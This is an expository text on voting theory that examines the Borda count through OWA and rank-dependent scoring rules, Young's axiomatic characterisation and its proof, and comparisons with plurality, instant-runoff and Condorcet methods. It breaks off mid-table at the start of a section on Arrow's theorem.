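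Scoring rules do not often elect a Condorcet loser. Doi and Nakamura report calculations by Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes (2000) for three candidates and 101 voters. When there is a Condorcet loser, plurality elects it with probability 4.7%. The probability falls to 0.5% at s = 0.3, 0.1% at s = 0.4 and zero at s = ½ (the Borda count), then rises to 4.5% at s = 1. So rules with nearly equal steps do nearly as well as the Borda count on average. But Doi and Nakamura prove that, apart from the Borda count, no scoring rule is uniformly safer than another. Even the rule with s = 0.499 elects a Condorcet loser in some profiles where plurality does not.

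### Do equal steps invent intensities?

A common objection is that voters only gave an order, while the Borda count treats each step in it as the same amount of preference. Suppose three voters cast A-B-C and two cast B-C-A. The Borda scores are A 6, B 7 and C 2, so B wins. Here are two sets of opinions, with merit out of 10, that would produce exactly these ballots:

| | Three voters (A-B-C) | Two voters (B-C-A) | Total merit |
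|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | A 10, B 1, C 0 | B 10, C 9, A 8 | A 46, B 23, C 18 |
| Case 2 | A 10, B 9, C 0 | B 10, C 1, A 0 | A 30, B 47, C 2 |

In the first case the Borda count elects a candidate with half of A's total merit. Borda points therefore do not measure how strongly anyone feels, and a defence that relied on that reading would fail.

Other scoring rules face the same problem. Plurality elects A, which is right in the first case and wrong in the second. Anyone who rejects s = ½ must choose another value, and plurality's value, s = 0, gives a voter's second choice no more credit than the last. Laplace argued that equal steps are the best guess when we know only the order.

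We sometimes know more than that. Most Lincoln voters in 1860, for example, probably thought Breckinridge far worse than the other three. But to use such knowledge, someone would have to decide which candidates are far apart and set the points accordingly, and few electorates would trust an official to do that. Laplace's assumption is easier to defend if the points must be fixed before anyone knows who is standing.

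The Borda count can accurately be described as a pairwise tally of how many voters prefer each candidate to each rival, but this does not answer the objection, because the distance between two candidates on a ballot still works as a measure of intensity. An A-B-C-D ballot adds 3 points to A's lead over D, while a ballot with D immediately above A takes away only 1, so the first voter has three times the weight of the second in the comparison between A and D. Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defends taking account of intensity in this way.

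Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, treat majority rule and the recognition of intensity as competing principles. They compare voting rules by how much each is likely to erode the principle it violates. By that standard, the Borda count does worse than majority rule, while plurality does better.

The hardest part of the objection to answer is that the points gap between two candidates depends on who else is standing. If B and C withdraw, the A-B-C-D voter adds only 1 point to A's lead over D instead of 3, even though she hasn't changed her mind about A or D.

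## In what sense is the Borda count an average?

The size of the steps settles how many points a candidate gets from each ballot. It is a separate decision how to combine the points from different ballots. The Borda count adds them up. Because every candidate gets a score from all n voters, dividing each total by n leaves the order unchanged, so the Borda count also ranks candidates by their mean score. Since place k earns m−k points,

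mean score = m − mean place.

The Borda winner is therefore the candidate with the best average place on the ballots.

The mean is also a compromise between a candidate's scores, because it minimizes the sum of squared differences from them. For n scores with mean s̄, the sum of squared differences from any number x is n(x − s̄)² plus a term that does not involve x, so it is smallest when x = s̄. Fujishige and Nakada (2026), in *Scoring Rules as Least-Squares Estimators*, apply this to whole ballots. They write each ballot as a list of scores, one per candidate, and show that the list of mean scores has the smallest total squared distance from the ballots. This holds for every scoring rule, but only the Borda count, with its equal steps, averages the ranks themselves.

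Squaring the differences gives scores far from the rest a lot of influence. Statisticians worried about outliers often use a median or a trimmed mean instead, and we can do the same with votes.

### Weights on a sorted list

The mean, the median and several other summaries belong to a family that Yager (1988), in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking*, introduced for decisions with several criteria. An *ordered weighted averaging operator*, or OWA operator, first sorts a list of n numbers from highest to lowest. Call the sorted numbers b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ ... ≥ bₙ. It then computes

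w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + ... + wₙbₙ,

where the weights w₁ to wₙ are fixed in advance, none is negative, and they add up to 1.

Here the list contains the scores that one candidate receives from the n voters. Each weight applies to a place in the sorted list, not to a particular voter. If w₁ is ½, each candidate's highest score gets half of the weight, even if candidates A and B received their highest scores from different voters. If two voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same.

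Equal weights of 1/n give the mean, and hence the Borda order. Putting all the weight on b₁ gives the maximum, and putting it all on bₙ gives the minimum. For an odd number of voters, putting it all on the middle place gives the median. A trimmed mean puts zero weight on one or more places at each end and equal weights on the rest.

### Two candidates under different weights

Suppose five voters rank five candidates as X-Y-P-Q-R, X-Y-Q-R-P, X-Y-R-P-Q, P-Y-Q-R-X and R-Q-Y-P-X. X scores 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, while Y scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2. P, Q and R each get 8 points in total.

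| Summary | Weights, from highest score to lowest | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (Borda) | ⅕, ⅕, ⅕, ⅕, ⅕ | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Median | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Maximum | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 |

We can see why the results differ by leaving the weights open. X's figure is 4(w₁ + w₂ + w₃), which equals 4 − 4w₄ − 4w₅. Y's is 3 − w₅. So X finishes ahead exactly when

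4w₄ + 3w₅ < 1.

The result depends on how much weight the two lowest scores get, which for X are the zeros from the two voters who rank X last. The mean gives those two scores ⅖ of the weight, enough to put Y ahead. The trimmed mean removes one of X's zeros and one of X's 4s, leaving the other zero in. The median gives no weight to either zero.

A candidate whom more than half the voters rank first always has a higher median score than any rival, the highest possible. Such a candidate can still lose under the Borda count, as we saw with Borda's threshold for plurality winners. For this reason, Bassett and Persky (1999), in *Robust Voting*, propose replacing Borda's mean with the median. They call a voting rule robust if it is insensitive to departures from majority opinion. The median is more robust than the mean in that sense, but it can also change abruptly. If one of X's three supporters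 moved X from first place to last, X's mean would fall from 2.4 to 1.6, while its median would fall from 4 to 0.

The median also avoids the argument about equal steps. With an odd number of voters, a candidate's median score is the score for its median place, so any points that decrease from each place to the next give the same order. The same is true of the minimum and maximum. The size of the steps matters only when we average scores from different places. But medians produce many ties, because with five candidates and an odd number of voters there are only five possible values. The maximum is worse still, because every candidate with at least one first place ties for the win. P and R would therefore tie with X.

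### When repeated ballots change nothing

García-Lapresta and Martínez-Panero (2017) study a wider family of rules in *Positional voting rules generated by aggregation functions and the role of duplication*. Each rule uses an *aggregation function* to combine the places a candidate holds on the ballots, with 1 for first, into a single number. This can be any function that gives 1 when all the places are 1, gives m when all are m, and never falls when a place gets worse. The candidate with the lowest number wins.

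All scoring rules fit this description, since an aggregation function can convert places to points and then average the points. But the family also contains rules whose results no scoring rule can reproduce. Suppose two voters rank the candidates A-C-B and one ranks them B-C-A. If we judge candidates by their worst place, C wins, and A and B tie because each has a last place. Every scoring rule puts A above B, because A has two first places and one last place, while B has one first place and two last places.

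The worst-place rule would give the same result if only one voter had cast A-C-B. A rule has this property, which García-Lapresta and Martínez-Panero call *duplication*, if adding a copy of a ballot already cast never changes the result.

They prove that an OWA rule satisfies duplication only if all its weight is on a candidate's best and worst places, in a proportion that stays the same for any number of voters. The main step of the proof uses a majority cycle. With the ballots A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each candidate has the scores 2, 1 and 0, so all three tie under any weights. Now add a second A-B-C ballot. The sorted scores become:

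- A: 2, 2, 1, 0
- B: 2, 1, 1, 0
- C: 2, 1, 0, 0

A's score exceeds B's by w₂, and B's exceeds C's by w₃. Duplication requires all three to remain tied, so the middle weights w₂ and w₃ must both be zero.

The Borda count fails the duplication condition, since the extra ballot gives A 5 points, B 4 and C 3. In most elections we want a rule that fails it. Suppose 99 people vote A-B-C and one votes C-B-A. Under duplication, the result must be the same as if one person had cast each distinct ballot, so A and C tie. García-Lapresta and Martínez-Panero accept that this looks unsuitable for voting. They suggest it for online polls where people can vote repeatedly, and for cases where each opinion should count once however many people hold it.

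### Discounting extreme scores

*Voting with Rank Dependent Scoring Rules* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) combines points for places on the ballot with OWA weights. A *rank-dependent scoring rule* converts each candidate's places into points, sorts the points and takes their sum, weighted by the OWA weights. With equal weights, it is an ordinary scoring rule.

Their main motive is to reduce the influence of unusual opinions. In their example, four travellers rank six restaurants:

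- A-C-B-D-E-F
- B-C-A-D-E-F
- D-C-A-E-B-F
- E-B-A-D-F-C

A wins the Borda count with 14 points, ahead of B with 13 and C with 12. Three of the four travellers put C second, but the fourth puts it last. If we drop each restaurant's highest and lowest scores and average the other two, C wins with 4, ahead of B with 3.5 and A with 3. Olympic diving and skating have used similar scoring methods. The London interbank rate, a benchmark for interest rates, averaged the middle 10 of 18 estimates, but people still manipulated it.

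Unequal weights can also favour candidates whose support is evenly spread. With the ballots A-C-B-D, C-B-A-D and D-B-A-C, the Borda count gives 5 points each to A (3, 1, 1), B (2, 2, 1) and C (3, 2, 0). B wins if each candidate's lowest score gets a weight of ½, the middle one ⅓ and the highest ⅙.

Goldsmith and colleagues expected trimming to make manipulation harder, because one voter's extreme score for a candidate might simply drop out. They tested this on computer-generated elections with ten voters and three to eight candidates, using 1,000 elections for each setting. In each election they picked a voter at random and searched all possible ballots for one that would give that voter a better result than a sincere ballot. They counted a tie for first place as a win, and they replaced any election in which the voter was already getting what he or she wanted. These are the percentages of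 elections with eight candidates in which Goldsmith and colleagues found a successful manipulation:

| How the voters' rankings arise | Borda | Drop 1 score at each end | Drop 2 at each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ranking equally likely | 43 | 38 | 31 | 23 |
| Every distribution of rankings equally likely | 44 | 37 | 32 | 25 |
| Random variations on five rankings | 35 | 29 | 24 | 16 |
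| Random variations on one ranking | 38 | 21 | 17 | 14 |
| Candidates on a line, voters prefer nearer ones | 62 | 29 | 24 | 16 |

Trimming helps most when the voters' opinions have a common structure, as in the last two rows. It makes little difference with three candidates. For example, when every ranking is equally likely, the figures are 13% for the Borda count, 14% and 15% for the two trimmed versions, and 0% for the median.

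The researchers also used judges' rankings from figure skating competitions in 1998, drawing ten ballots at a time from each of 20 sets of results. Manipulation succeeded in about 33% of elections on average under the Borda count and about 5% when they dropped the highest and lowest scores. These rates exclude elections in which the chosen judge had no reason to manipulate. The judges agreed so much that the researchers sometimes had to draw 10,000 elections to get 1,000 usable ones.

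Both experiments involve a single manipulator who knows how everyone else has voted. Dropping a candidate's highest and lowest score can remove one dishonest low score, but if two voters conspire, the other low score still counts.

### Other things that weights can mean

OWA weights are different from the points in a scoring rule, though the two are easy to confuse. A scoring rule for m candidates has m numbers, and a second place always earns the same amount. An OWA operator across n voters has n weights, and the effect of a second place depends on the candidate's scores from the other voters. In the restaurant example, changing the 4 points for second place would affect every restaurant's second places, whereas trimming removes one of C's second places and keeps the other two.

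Committee elections use OWA operators differently. In *Finding a Collective Set of Items*, Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang (2014) apply the operator separately to each voter. They sort the voter's scores for the members of a possible committee and compute the weighted sum, so there is one weight per seat. They then add up the results for all voters and choose the committee with the highest total.

With equal weights, this becomes *k-Borda*, which elects the k candidates with the highest Borda scores. If all the weight is on a voter's highest-ranked member, it becomes the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which judges a committee by how well each voter likes his or her favourite member. Skowron and colleagues compare the two on six voters who have to fill three seats:

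| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A-B-C-E-F-D |
| 2 | F-A-D-C-E-B |
| 1 | E-D-B-C-F-A |

The Borda scores are A 23, B 15, C 15, F 14, E 13 and D 10, so k-Borda elects A, B and C. The same three voters rank these candidates as their top three. Chamberlin–Courant elects A, E and F, so all six voters get their first choice.

The tendency to reward the largest group also appears in simulations by Boratyn and Stolicki (2026), in *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules*. They assigned candidates to parties and compared each party's share of the seats with its share of the points. The k-Borda rule was usually the least proportional of the six rules they tested. It favoured large parties, and larger committees did not reduce the bias.

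### What unequal weights give up

When two districts merge, each candidate's Borda score is the sum of its scores in the two districts, so officials can count each district separately and report only the totals. If X is ahead of Y in both districts, X is also ahead overall. This additivity is the basis of consistency, one of the axioms that characterise the Borda count.

If we weight voters' scores unequally, a candidate can win in every district and still lose when the ballots are pooled. Goldsmith and colleagues give an example in which three voters cast A-B-C-D-E, B-C-A-D-E and D-E-A-C-B. A's scores are 4, 2 and 2, and B's are 3, 4 and 0. If we drop each candidate's highest and lowest scores, B wins with 3 to A's 2. If three districts each have these same three ballots, B wins in all of them. But if we pool the nine ballots and again drop one highest and one lowest score for each candidate,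 A wins with an average of 18/7 to B's 17/7, because only one of B's three zeros is dropped.

Dropping a third of the scores at each end would keep B ahead here, but using a fixed proportion does not solve the general problem. Take the median with four candidates and two districts of three voters:

| | X's scores | Y's scores | Higher median |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 3, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | X, by 3 to 2 |
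| District 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | X, by 1 to 0 |
| Together | 3, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | Y, by 2 to 1 |

X and Y have equal Borda scores in each district (6 in the first and 2 in the second), so they also tie overall.

With unequal weights, a candidate's total is also no longer a sum of pairwise votes, which is what prevents a Condorcet loser from winning under the Borda count. Suppose three voters cast B-C-A-D, C-D-A-B and D-B-A-C. A loses to each rival by 2 to 1 and has 3 Borda points, against 5 for each of the others. Yet A wins if all the weight goes to each candidate's lowest score, because A is the only one whom nobody ranks last. Goldsmith and colleagues also prove that no rank-dependent scoring rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there are at least three candidates and five voters.

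## Which axioms single out the Borda count?

Because the Borda count adds up points in equal steps, a candidate who wins in two separate districts also wins when their ballots are combined, and the result depends only on the pairwise counts. In 1974 the mathematician H. Peyton Young showed that, conversely, any rule that satisfies one condition about merging electorates, one about pairwise ties and two very mild ones must be the Borda count.

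In social choice theory, a characterisation is a theorem showing that only one voting rule satisfies a given set of conditions, called axioms. Anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept the rule, so an opponent of the Borda count has to say which axiom is wrong.

### Young's theorem

The theorem is about rules that choose a winner or several tied winners. It holds the number of candidates fixed, but the rule has to work for any finite number of voters. In the form that Merlin gives, it states that exactly one such rule is neutral, consistent and faithful and has the cancellation property, namely the Borda count. The four axioms are:

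- *Neutrality*: if we rename the candidates, the winners change names in the same way. If A wins with the ballots A-B-C and A-C-B, then B must win with B-A-C and B-C-A.
- *Faithfulness*: if there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins alone. A single A-B-C ballot elects A.
- *Consistency*: if two separate electorates have any winners in common, those common winners are exactly the winners when the electorates merge. If A and B tie in one district and A wins alone in another, A must win alone in the merged district.
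- *Cancellation*: if every pairwise contest is a tie, all the candidates tie for the win. With the two ballots A-B-C and C-B-A, every contest ends 1–1, so A, B and C must all tie.

As we saw earlier, the Borda count ties all three candidates on these two ballots, but plurality leaves out B. Plurality therefore violates cancellation.

With three or more candidates, none of the axioms is redundant. Nagahisa (長久, 2022), in *ボルダルールの公理化定理に関して*, gives four rules that each violate just one of them:

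- Neutrality: use the Borda count, but unless all the candidates tie, settle ties for first place by a fixed list of names.
- Consistency: elect a lone voter's favourite, but declare a complete tie whenever there are two or more voters.
- Faithfulness: elect the candidate with the lowest Borda score.
- Cancellation: square the Borda points on each ballot before adding them up.

### Why no other rule satisfies the axioms

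Young's proof uses some graph theory. Nagahisa replaces the graph theory with linear algebra, and Brandl and Peters (2019), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, adapt the same plan to a related rule. The plan has four steps and applies to any rule that satisfies the axioms. The *margin* of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x.

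The first step is to prove that only the margins matter. Suppose two separate groups of voters, P and Q, have the same margins. Let a third group, R, cast P's ballots with the rankings reversed. If we merge P and R, every head-to-head contest is a tie, because each preference in P is matched by its opposite in R. The same happens if we merge Q and R, since Q has the same margins as P. By cancellation, all the candidates tie in both merged groups.

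Merging all three groups amounts to adding P to a complete tie between Q and R, so by consistency the winners are P's winners. It also amounts to adding Q to a complete tie between P and R, so the winners are Q's winners. P and Q therefore have the same winners, which means that all voters count equally, though the axioms did not explicitly require this. Consistency also implies that copying every ballot the same number of times changes nothing, so only the relative sizes of the margins matter.

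The second step splits the margins into two parts. Add up a candidate's margins over all its rivals and call the sum its *net score*. With four candidates, this is the total on the 3, 1, −1, −3 scale, and with any number it puts the candidates in the same order as the Borda score. We can then write

margin of x over y = (net score of x − net score of y)/m + remainder.

In the earlier election, two voters cast A-B-C-D and one casts B-C-D-A. A wins every pairwise contest, but B has the highest Borda score. The net scores are A 3, B 5, C −1 and D −7.

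| Contest | Margin | Part from the Borda scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| B over C | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C over D | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| D over A | −1 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| A over C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B over D | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The remainder is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 1.5. Without this cycle, A would lose to B.

The remainder always consists of cycles. Because all the net scores add up to zero, the Borda parts of a candidate's margins add up to its whole net score. Its remainders must therefore add up to zero, so a candidate who beats somebody in the remainder also loses to somebody. If we go from a candidate to one it beats, then to one that candidate beats, and so on, we eventually return to someone we have already visited. That gives us a cycle, which we can subtract, and we can repeat this until nothing is left. We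 can also break long cycles into cycles of three. The four-way cycle above is the sum of "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" and "A beats C, C beats D, D beats A", because the two results between A and C cancel out.

The third step shows that such a cycle must produce a complete tie. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, and all other contests are ties. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, the margins stay the same, so by neutrality A, B and C either all win or all lose. If we swap the names A and B, the cycle runs backwards, but the set of winners stays the same. When we merge the original election with the backwards one, consistency means the merged election also has the same winners. All its margins are zero, so by cancellation everyone wins, which means everyone also won the original election.

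Adding a complete tie to an election never changes the winners, so the cyclic part has no effect. Only the Borda scores can matter.

At this point the rule could still elect the candidate with the lowest Borda score or declare a tie every time. The last step uses faithfulness to exclude both possibilities. Two ballots form a pair for B if they both rank B first and put the others in opposite orders, as B-A-C-D and B-D-C-A do. By faithfulness each ballot alone elects B, so by consistency the pair elects B.

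If we combine a pair for A with a pair for B, A and B each beat C and D by 2, and the other contests are ties. A and B are interchangeable, so they win or lose together. If C were among the winners, adding a pair for C would make C the only winner. But then we would have one pair each for A, B and C, and these three would have to win or lose together. So C cannot win, and neither can D, which leaves A and B as the winners. The same argument works for a group of any size.

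We can now rebuild the Borda scores from such groups. Four copies of the three-voter election have net scores of B 20, A 12, C −4 and D −28. We get the same scores from one pair for B, two groups of pairs for A and B, and three groups of pairs for A, B and C. B is the only candidate who wins in every group, so by consistency B wins the election. In general, we use groups for the top candidate, the top two, the top three and so on. The number of groups of each kind is proportional to the gap in score between the last candidate included and the next one. The candidates who win in every group are those with the highest Borda score.

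### What consistency implies without cancellation

Consistency is a strong condition even without cancellation. John Smith in 1973 and Young in 1974 each worked out which rules satisfy it and treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. Their theorem is about social welfare functions, which rank all the candidates, so consistency here applies to each pair of candidates. If one electorate ranks x above y and the other ranks x above or level with y, the merged electorate must rank x above y. If x and y are level in both, they must be level in the merged electorate.

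Smith and Young found that the only such rules are scoring rules and sequences of scoring rules in which each rule breaks the ties left by the ones before it.

A further condition, *continuity*, rules out the combinations. It applies to a sequence of elections in which the share of voters casting each ranking approaches a limit. If x is ahead of or level with y in every election, x must also be ahead or level at the limit. Merlin gives an example of a rule that violates this, which ranks candidates by first places and breaks ties by second places. If slightly more than half of the voters cast A-B-C and the rest cast B-C-A, A is ahead of B, however small the majority. At exactly half and half, A and B tie on first places, and B is ahead because all of the A-B-C voters put it second.

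The theorem does not require higher places to earn more points, so a rule that gives the most points for last place also satisfies its conditions. We need a condition like faithfulness to exclude it.

### A version for full rankings

In *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981) prove a similar theorem for rules that rank all the candidates. They keep neutrality, consistency (for each pair) and cancellation, but replace faithfulness with a form of monotonicity. Under this condition, if x is ahead of or tied with y, and one voter who preferred z to x changes to preferring x to z, then x must finish strictly ahead of y. The Borda count is the only ranking method that satisfies all four conditions.

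Nitzan and Rubinstein's theorem also allows a voter to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Borda's proof that his method of separate pairwise votes agrees with the order of merit assumed that the votes came from rankings. The theorem justifies adding up the pairwise votes even when they don't come from rankings. Nitzan and Rubinstein compare each voter to one round of a tournament in which every player meets every other once. Organisers who want a method that satisfies the four conditions have to rank the players by total wins.

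The proof first establishes *reversal symmetry*, meaning that if every voter reverses their ballot, the result reverses too. Suppose x is ahead of y before the reversal and still ahead or level afterwards. If we combine the original and reversed electorates, x must be ahead by consistency. But every pairwise contest in the combined electorate is a tie, so x and y must be level by cancellation. This is a contradiction, so y must be ahead after the reversal.

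### Comparison with plurality and instant-runoff voting

Reversal symmetry is one of several conditions used to compare voting rules. Another is the *Pareto condition*, which requires that y not win if every voter prefers x to y. *Monotonicity*, in its usual form for winners, means that a winner still wins if some voters move it up their ballots without reordering the other candidates. *Participation* means that a group of voters with the same ranking never get a worse winner by voting than by staying home.

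| Condition | Borda count | Reason for the Borda entry | Plurality | Instant-runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Yes | x earns more points than y on every ballot | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Moving up adds to a candidate's total and to nobody else's | Yes | No |
| Participation | Yes | A new ballot gives more points to x than to anyone below x, so it cannot help them overtake x | Yes | No |
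| Reversal symmetry | Yes | A total of S becomes n(m−1) − S, so the order reverses | No | No |

One election shows why instant-runoff voting fails two of these conditions. Six voters rank the candidates A-B-C, five rank them B-C-A and six rank them C-B-A. B has the fewest first places and drops out, and C then beats A 11 to 6.

If two of the A-B-C voters had stayed at home, A would have had only four first places and dropped out instead of B, and B would then have beaten C by 9 to 6. These two voters prefer B to C, so voting gave them a worse result. If they had voted C-A-B, moving C from last place to first, A would again have dropped out with four first places and B would have beaten C by 9 to 8, so moving C up would have made it lose.

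Borda's 21 ballots show that plurality violates reversal symmetry. A wins with 8 first places, but 13 voters rank A last, so A wins again if everyone reverses their ballots. Instant-runoff voting also violates it, for example with four A-B-C ballots, four B-C-A and three C-A-B. C is eliminated first, and A then beats B by 7 to 4. When the ballots are reversed, B is eliminated first, and A then beats C by 7 to 4.

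Every scoring rule with falling points satisfies the first three conditions, so they give little reason to prefer the Borda count to other scoring rules. Reversal symmetry excludes more rules, but with four or more candidates it still allows some with unequal steps, such as the four-candidate rule with points 3, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.

### Other kinds of ballots and results

Young's axioms also help extend the Borda count to new settings. In *The Borda class*, Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021) study ballots that rank only the top k of m candidates. The ranked candidates get their usual points, from m−1 down to m−k, but there are several ways to score the others. The pessimistic version gives each of them 0 points, the optimistic version gives m−k−1, and the averaged version gives (m−k−1)/2, the average of the points left over.

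Only the averaged version satisfies cancellation. Suppose two voters rank only A, one ranks B-C-A, and one ranks C-B-A. If we treat unranked candidates as tied below the ranked ones, every pairwise contest is a tie. A has 4 points. B and C each have 3 from the two full ballots, plus any points they get from the two short ones. The pessimistic version leaves them at 3, so A wins. The optimistic version raises them to 5, so B and C tie for first. The averaged version raises them to 4, so all three candidates tie, as cancellation requires.

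The pessimistic version can also elect a Condorcet loser, which the ordinary Borda count never does. In an example from Terzopoulou and Endriss, four voters rank only A, and five others put A last behind B, C and D in various orders. A loses every head-to-head contest by 5 to 4 but wins the election with 12 points to 10 for each of the others. Under the averaged version, the others get 14 points each and beat A.

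Brandl and Peters consider a different kind of result. Their Borda mean rule divides the candidates into two groups, those with above-average Borda scores and those with below-average ones, and a candidate with an exactly average score can go in either. One use would be dividing a class into beginners and advanced learners based on several teachers' rankings. In the three-voter election the average Borda score is 4.5, so A and B form the upper group. A Condorcet winner always belongs to the upper group and a Condorcet loser to the lower one. (Repeating the procedure within the upper group leads to Nanson's rule, a Condorcet method.)

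The Borda mean rule is the only rule of this kind that satisfies neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and a stronger form of cancellation. Under this form, a candidate who ties with every rival can go in either group, whatever the results among the other candidates.

In *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking*, Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé (2026) rank individuals by the performance of their teams. They sort the teams into classes, and each team earns one point for every class below its own. An individual's score is the total points of all their teams. In their example, authors earn 2 points for a paper in the best of three journals, 1 for the second and 0 for the third, and joint papers count in full for each author. One condition in their characterisation is that adding a team to the lowest class changes nothing, so a paper in the worst journal neither helps nor harms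 its authors. Another is a weak form of consistency, which applies only when the two rankings have the same number of classes.

### Does cancellation assume the conclusion?

Suppose first, second and third place earn 1, s and 0 points. With the two ballots A-B-C and C-B-A, A and C each get 1 point and B gets 2s. Cancellation requires all three to tie, so s must be ½. Among scoring rules, the axiom is therefore equivalent to requiring equal steps between ranks, which is what a defender of the Borda count is supposed to justify.

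Nagahisa similarly objects that cancellation comes close to prescribing the Borda count in one special case, whereas an axiom should be as far as possible from the rule it supports. He also doubts that the axiom is right. Suppose two voters rank ten candidates in opposite orders. Cancellation requires a ten-way tie, but it may seem fairer to choose a candidate near the middle of both ballots than one whom one voter ranks first and the other last.

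The requirement is even less obvious with these four ballots:

- B-A-C-D
- D-C-B-A
- C-A-B-D
- D-A-B-C

Every pairwise contest is a 2–2 tie. A has three second places and a last place, while B has one first place and three thirds. Cancellation implies these two records are equally good. Someone who thinks first places deserve extra credit, or last places an extra penalty, has no reason to agree.

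The argument for cancellation is that it does not refer to points. If the voters split evenly on every pair, no majority prefers one candidate to another, so there is no majority reason to favour anyone. Many supporters of Condorcet can accept this. Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise contests won, also declares a complete tie when every contest is tied, as do other Condorcet methods that rely only on margins. Cancellation leads to the Borda count only when combined with consistency.

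Replacing cancellation with other axioms does not avoid the problem. In *Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences*, Kelly and Qi (2018) turn the double swap from the earlier proof of equal steps into an axiom. If two voters rank x and y next to each other but in opposite orders, and both voters swap them, the winners must stay the same. The Borda count is the only scoring rule that satisfies this axiom, even for a fixed number of voters. But the axiom explicitly treats a one-place move at the top of one ballot as equal to a one-place move at the bottom of another.

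As Suzuki and colleagues recount, Farkas and Nitzan showed in 1979 that the Borda winner is the candidate whom we can bring to the top of every ballot with the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates. A candidate in place k needs k−1 swaps, so the candidate who needs the fewest swaps overall has the best average place. Counting all swaps equally is another way of assuming equal steps.

Supporters of plurality can also cite a theorem, reported by Merlin, that Jeffrey Richelson proved and Stephen Ching later strengthened. It shows that plurality is the only rule that treats voters and candidates alike, is consistent, and never changes its winners when we remove a candidate whom every voter ranks below some particular rival. The Borda count violates this last condition. In the earlier election with three A-B-C ballots and two B-C-A ballots, B won and every voter ranked B above C. If we remove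 C, A beats B by 3 to 2.

Young's theorem therefore gives a strong argument for the Borda count to people who already think that only pairwise preferences should count. Those who think that places on the ballot matter in themselves need another argument for equal steps, such as Laplace's.

### Is consistency worth giving up Condorcet methods?

People who accept cancellation but want the Condorcet winner to win have to reject consistency. Here is an election with two districts:

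| | Ballots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 2 A-B-C, 2 B-C-A, 2 C-A-B | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 4 to 2 |
| District 2 | 2 B-A-C, 1 A-B-C | B beats A by 2 to 1 and C by 3 to 0 |
| Together | All nine | A beats B by 5 to 4 and C by 5 to 4 |

Any rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally must declare a three-way tie in District 1. A Condorcet method elects B in District 2, so consistency requires B to win the combined election. But A is the Condorcet winner of the combined election, so a Condorcet method must elect A. Therefore, no Condorcet method that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally is consistent. The Borda count elects B in the combined election, with 11 points to A's 10 and C's 6.

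Consistency is appealing because it seems strange that B can be a winner in both districts but lose when officials count the same ballots together. If that can happen, whoever decides whether to pool the ballots may be able to decide the election. Condorcet methods can also fail participation, a closely related axiom which says that voting should never give voters a worse winner than abstaining. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method fails it when there are four or more candidates.

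A defender of Condorcet can reply that the voters in District 1 prefer A to B by 4 to 2, even though the district's result is a tie. Consistency treats their ballots as uninformative about that choice, although these ballots give A its majority over B in the whole electorate. When everyone votes in one election for one office, the defender can reasonably ask why the result in an arbitrary subgroup should matter.

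Kemeny's rule satisfies Condorcet's principle together with a different form of consistency. It chooses the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible, and it always puts a Condorcet winner first. Brandl and Peters note that Young and Arthur Levenglick characterised it in 1978 with the same axioms that Brandl and Peters use for the Borda mean rule. Consistency here means that if two electorates have a best ranking in common, that whole ranking must also be a best ranking for the merged electorate. In the example, District 1 has three equally good rankings, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, while the best ranking in District 2 is B-A-C. The districts have no best ranking in common, so the condition does not apply, and Kemeny's rule can choose A-B-C for the combined election.

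This version does not guarantee that a candidate who wins in each of two groups also wins when the groups are combined. That guarantee matters most when the purpose of an election is to fill one post, so Young's form of consistency is more natural there, and one has to choose between it and Condorcet's principle. Consistency is easier to defend when districts or committees reach separate decisions that somebody later combines. In a single election with a fixed electorate, the majority's preference between A and B seems at least as important.

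Arrow's impossibility theorem keeps the electorate fixed, so none of its conditions corresponds to Young's consistency axiom. Nagahisa regrets that this makes Young's theorem hard to compare with Arrow's. Maskin's characterisation of the Borda count is easier to compare with Arrow's theorem because it weakens one of Arrow's conditions.

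## Does the Borda count escape Arrow's impossibility theorem?

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known theorem in social choice theory in 1950 and 1951. With three or more candidates, no social welfare function (a rule that ranks all the candidates) satisfies all four of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule produces a ranking for every possible profile.
- *Pareto condition*: if every voter prefers x to y, x finishes above y.
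- *Nondictatorship*: there is no voter whose preferences always become the result.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA): the order of x and y in the result depends only on how each voter orders x and y.

The Borda count satisfies the first three conditions but violates IIA, so it is no exception to the theorem. The only way to defend it is to argue that a good rule need not satisfy IIA. Maskin makes that argument in the *Journal of Political Economy* (2025). He replaces IIA with a weaker condition and proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies both this condition and some mild axioms.

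His example of the violation has 100 voters and gives 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places:

| | 45 voters | 55 voters | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
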